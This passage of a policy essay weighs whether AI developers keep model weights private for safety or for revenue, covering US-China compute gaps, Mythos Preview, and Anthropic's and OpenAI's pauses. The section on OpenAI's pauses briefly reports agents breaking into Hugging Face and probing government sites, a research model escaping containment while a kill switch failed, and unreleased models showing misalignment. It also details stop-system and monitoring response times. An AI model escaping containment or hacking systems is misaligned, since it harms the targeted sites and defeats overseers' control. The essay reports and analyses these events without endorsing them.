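The gap may last. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 the shortage of fast memory will limit Huawei less and the weakness of each chip will limit it more. American companies also plan to spend more. According to the think tank Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in one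 year, or about nine times as much per company per year.

But China lags by less than the gap in computing power would suggest. With a ninefold gap, and with each side getting nine times as much for its money each year, the earlier arithmetic puts China a year behind. Most measurements put it four to eight months behind. American computing power is split among several developers and serves hundreds of millions of users, so no single training run gets most of it. Chinese developers also benefit from published methods, and perhaps from distillation.

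Parrack thinks computing power will matter more as AI takes over AI research, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If so, the lag could grow even if Chinese developers keep learning their rivals' methods. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States does not.

Chinese companies have reduced their disadvantage by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power they use remotely at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the estimated capacity of the Huawei campus.

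A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to restrict this. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

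A smaller loss would delay a developer less. If a developer can do nine times as much with the same money each year, losing half its computing power once would set it back by ln 2 / ln 9 of a year, or about four months. That would nearly double the four-month lag Epoch measured, but it would not stop the developer from catching up. The rule is also too recent to have affected the measurements, and Chinese developers may find ways around it.

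Anthropic has called for tighter chip controls and action against distillation to secure the American lead. It would gain commercially from both, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

### Chinese open models in American companies

An open model weakens a recall only if people can use it, and many American companies already use open models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American businesses were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The Record's account of their report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples.

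American infrastructure makes this easier. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the chips and cloud services in which the United States leads also help Chinese models spread. Companies can rent access to a large open model on those clouds, and criminals may be able to as well.

People without access to a data centre have to wait longer, though perhaps not much longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year. After that, even pressure on cloud companies would not keep the ability from someone with a good home computer.

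A recall is easier to justify when businesses already run an open model they can fall back on. But their use of that model also makes the recall less likely to stay effective, because software, guides and experienced staff for it are already in place.

The committee chairs regard Chinese models as a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to compete with them. American alternatives would reduce companies' dependence on Chinese developers, but a stronger American open model would also shorten the time everyone needs to build an equivalent model.

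## Safety time or commercial advantage

In the months before rivals match a model, governments and software companies can prepare for what it can do, and its developer can sell something nobody else offers. Developers that keep their weights private tend to stress safety, while many supporters of open weights suspect that revenue matters more. Hosting serves both safety and revenue, so the best evidence of a developer's priorities is what it does when safety costs it money.

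### OpenAI's reasons for the GPT-3 API

OpenAI was open about its commercial motive. When it explained in 2020 why it was selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model, it began with revenue, which "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". It then said that models this large were too expensive for most smaller companies to run, but that an API would let those companies benefit from them. It mentioned misuse last, saying that an API felt "inherently safer" because OpenAI could adjust access later.

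These reasons are compatible as long as the safest arrangement is also the most profitable. They conflict when a model that sells well turns out to be dangerous, or when an old model has become harmless enough to publish but still earns money. In its explanation, OpenAI does not say which reason would take priority in these cases.

### The case that hosting buys time

Developers cannot find every danger before release. OpenAI told NTIA in 2024 that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it also learns from how people use its models. Hosting lets it act on what it learns. Shevlane adds that a model's effects can change after release, for instance if someone builds another technology that makes the model more dangerous.

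Shevlane compares hosted models to laboratories that print DNA to order. Customers have to send in their orders, so the laboratories can screen each order for material that could go into a biological weapon. The laboratories also make money from the service, but that does not make the screening less useful.

Defenders of hosting do not claim that it can keep an ability scarce forever. OpenAI told NTIA that frontier abilities would eventually spread widely. It suggested that developers could give operators of critical infrastructure early access to a model so that they can strengthen their defences, and could warn them before a wide release, much as security researchers keep a flaw secret until someone has fixed it. For biological attacks, where preparation might not involve AI at all, OpenAI recommended better screening of DNA orders and faster detection of new diseases.

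OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a period when AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. If so, the value of custody depends on what defenders accomplish in that period, because if nobody repairs anything, keeping the weights private only postpones the danger.

### The case that it mainly protects revenue

A company that holds every copy of a model can set the price, refuse to serve competitors and change the terms. Customers who dislike the new terms cannot take the model elsewhere. AI Frontiers calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a few companies.

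Regulation can strengthen these companies' position, even when it is justified. AI Frontiers argues that closed developers can comply more easily with export controls, licensing and liability rules because they control how people use their models. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licensing and export controls on frontier models.

Critics can also point out that OpenAI became more open when it faced stronger competition. In January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Altman admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August. Fortune notes that an open model could also help OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API.

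Competition probably influenced the decision, but DeepSeek's open model also gave attackers a substitute, which reduced the safety benefit of withholding a similar model. A developer that cared only about safety might have changed its mind at the same time.

### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights have arguments that do not depend on anyone's motives. Outsiders can check a published model for hidden faults, such as a tendency to plant security holes in code, before they build it into a product. AI Frontiers adds that a company running its own copy knows its data stays in-house, rather than having to rely on a hosted provider's promise to keep it private.

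In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) agree that more people can test an open model, but they think comparisons with open-source software go too far. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source software can often trace its cause and fix it. Companies that publish weights often withhold the training data, so outsiders may detect a bias without learning where it came from. Shevlane thinks developers of hosted models could let academics study a model's inner workings remotely. That would allow some of the same scrutiny, but the developer would choose which academics get access.

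Another argument is that society should not rely so heavily on developers' safeguards. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair software, and fertiliser sellers can control who buys ingredients for explosives. These defences also work against the misuse of stolen and distilled models. OpenAI recommends similar measures in its comment to NTIA, so the disagreement is mostly about whether they have to be ready before somebody publishes a dangerous model. Anthropic says defending the world's computer systems might take years, which is a good reason to start before the weights are public.

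Open weights also spread power, though less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Nobel and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. They also argue that nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3 without the training data. Meta gave up control of each model it published but kept much of its influence over the next one, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

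The remaining argument is that open models behind the frontier add little risk. In August 2025, an AI Frontiers article argued that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages, and that governments should not restrict open models without stronger evidence. That position is harder to defend now that an open model, GLM-5.3, has written working attacks on Firefox. An open model behind the frontier adds little danger if attackers can already use an equally capable model, but filters on the leading hosted models often prevent attackers from using them this way.

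Some supporters of open weights accept part of the case for custody. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting an open release. As of July 2026, its author had seen no public evidence of an open model that made it much easier to cause mass casualties or comparable harm, but he believed one would eventually appear. He would let a government block a release only if the model made such harm much easier to cause than existing tools do and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

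This is close to the question of whether a recalled model has substitutes, which determines how much a recall achieves. It also puts the two sides closer together than their rhetoric suggests. According to dri.es, Amodei has denied supporting a ban on open models, called those without dangerous abilities a public good, and backed mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

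### Conduct that would distinguish the motives

Keeping the weights private reveals almost nothing about a developer's motive, because a cautious company and a greedy one would both do it. Decisions that cost the developer money reveal more:

| Situation | If safety comes first | If revenue comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model has a dangerous ability | The developer delays or narrows the release, even if the model would sell | It releases the model once customers will pay, unless a scandal would cost more |
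| Defenders could use the model to prepare | It gives them early access, including competitors | It gives priority to the best customers |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards | It keeps its own where they still prevent harm | It drops the expensive ones |
| Outsiders doubt its claims | It lets them test the model | It publishes only what helps sales |
| Rivals publish an equivalent model | It lifts restrictions that no longer protect anyone | It keeps whatever restrictions are profitable |

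Safety and commercial advantage conflict less in practice than in theory. A company that wants to earn money for decades has reason to avoid disasters, and a reputation for caution can attract customers.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It had already used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

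Anthropic gave 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to the model. The partners included Google, which develops competing models. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits would have cost Anthropic less than their face value, but it gave up the revenue from a general release.

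Sceptics suspected that the claims about Mythos were marketing. Marcus quotes one in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* who found them overhyped and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Britain's AI Security Institute did evaluate it, and reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Willison, the developer who later logged Fable 5's shutdown, considered the risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

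Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later, combining about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of it. Some people had considered the two models equal because they had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview or tests so easy that they barely separated the models.

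Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

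The review supports Anthropic's decision, since a model that writes exploits so well would have been dangerous if many people had access to it. The rise in recorded vulnerabilities suggests that defenders used the time, though the extra spending may have helped them as much as the model did.

But the period of restricted access was short. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class with filters. The launch came before Anthropic's own 90-day deadline for reporting what the partners had learned. Anthropic also planned to charge participants for the restricted model once their credits ran out, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and in October it opened three tiers of access to qualifying security professionals. Anthropic can charge defenders and still protect them, but charging means it also earns money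 from the restriction.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic weakened its safety policy by removing language that had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That language implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic said the science of testing models was too immature to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.

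Competition was another reason Anthropic eased its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its word.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but became more positive. The old promise already had an escape clause, which originally applied only in an extreme emergency but was later revised to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also worried that other companies would use the change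 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular reports on the risks of its models. It still decides what to leave out of the reports, and it must submit them for outside review only in narrow circumstances.

OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it might adjust its own safeguard requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Neither company, then, promises to accept the full disadvantage of being cautious while its rivals move ahead. That could reflect greed, or a sincere belief that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead.

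Such a condition is partly reasonable for recall, because a recall is less useful when substitutes exist. But the developer judges whether the rival's model is really equivalent, and the developer has revenue at stake.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some work in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said the new security requirements had caused great cost and delay.

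OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for this. A company interested only in next quarter's revenue probably wouldn't accept these costs, but one trying to recover from a public embarrassment might.

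The delay was short for the model that prompted much of this work. On September 1, two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's new model, Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level, and described stronger safeguards for its release. In 2024, OpenAI had told NTIA that it would not deploy a model with Critical risk unless safeguards reduced the risk to "Medium". Astra's rating describes its ability before safeguards, so releasing it did not necessarily break that promise. But outsiders must rely heavily on OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards are sufficient.

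OpenAI paused training again that month. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) traces the pause to September 20, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment, and reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

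OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping models on the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job, and is designed to stop output even if the system fails. The decision takes much longer. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. They then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work, so the whole response could take just over an hour.

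Control Room covers research, so it does not show how fast OpenAI could withdraw a model from customers. The pauses also involved models in development, so they are evidence that OpenAI will delay a future product, which is easier than withdrawing one that people already pay for.

Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has since proposed shared rules that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. Shared rules would reduce that disadvantage and could improve safety if someone other than the developers checked compliance.

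### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can profit from a model it withholds altogether by using it to write code and improve the next model. Rivals get neither the model nor its answers, so the developer's lead may grow. Withholding a model is therefore a less clear sacrifice of revenue for safety than it seems.

Withholding a model from release protects people from customers who would misuse it, but not from the model's own behaviour during research. In August, Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal evaluation in which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test the full extent of their hacking abilities.

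Outsiders can rarely tell why a company has withheld a model, or even that it has. Williams and Freund therefore welcome Anthropic's promise to include an internal model in its risk reports when it decides the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

### Whether recall encourages early release

A developer that can withdraw a model may test it less carefully because it expects to repair mistakes later, and this could cancel the benefit of hosting. In the earlier illustrative calculation, if a recall prevented 80% of the harm still to come, hosting would be better than open release. That advantage would disappear if weaker testing raised the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to just over 14%.

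OpenAI's reasoning makes the concern plausible. It calls its approach "iterative deployment": releasing increasingly capable models gradually and learning from their use. Learning from use is sensible when mistakes are small and reversible, but it can become an excuse for leaving testing to customers. By April 2025, critics had accused OpenAI of lowering its safety standards to release models faster. That month, it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

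Other cases point the opposite way. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, even though it could have sold the model to everyone and recalled it later. It also tested Fable 5 at length before launch, though Amazon's finding shows that a model may still need to be recalled after extensive testing.

None of these cases shows what the developer would have done if it could not recall its model. Competition also encourages early release, including among developers that publish their weights. Comparing how long companies test hosted and open models of similar ability would help, but it would not settle the question, because open models may need more testing. OpenAI says their developers should also test what happens when somebody retrains the model to do harm, so an open release should take longer even if hosted developers are careful.

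A developer could reduce the problem by ignoring the option of recall when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, at least for dangers that could kill many people. Recall would then be a precaution against dangers the tests missed. This would delay some useful models, but a recall could easily come too late to prevent deaths on that scale.

### Motives and results

A developer's motive for keeping custody of its weights does not determine whether doing so protects anyone. OpenAI built the GPT-3 API partly to earn money, and hosting later let it cut off state-linked hackers. It withheld the full GPT-2 out of caution, but students replicated the model.

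A developer's motives help predict what it will do next. A company that cares mainly about revenue may protect people well while safety measures cost little, then hesitate to recall its most important product. Outside rules can make its motives matter less by requiring the recall.

Past conduct is an imperfect guide to such a decision. The public sees the restrictions and pauses that companies announce, but usually not the warnings they dismissed or the recalls they considered and rejected. Nobody can observe what attackers would have done if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only under a government order, and OpenAI's pauses applied to models it had not yet released, so neither company has shown that it would voluntarily give up a model that brings in much of its revenue.
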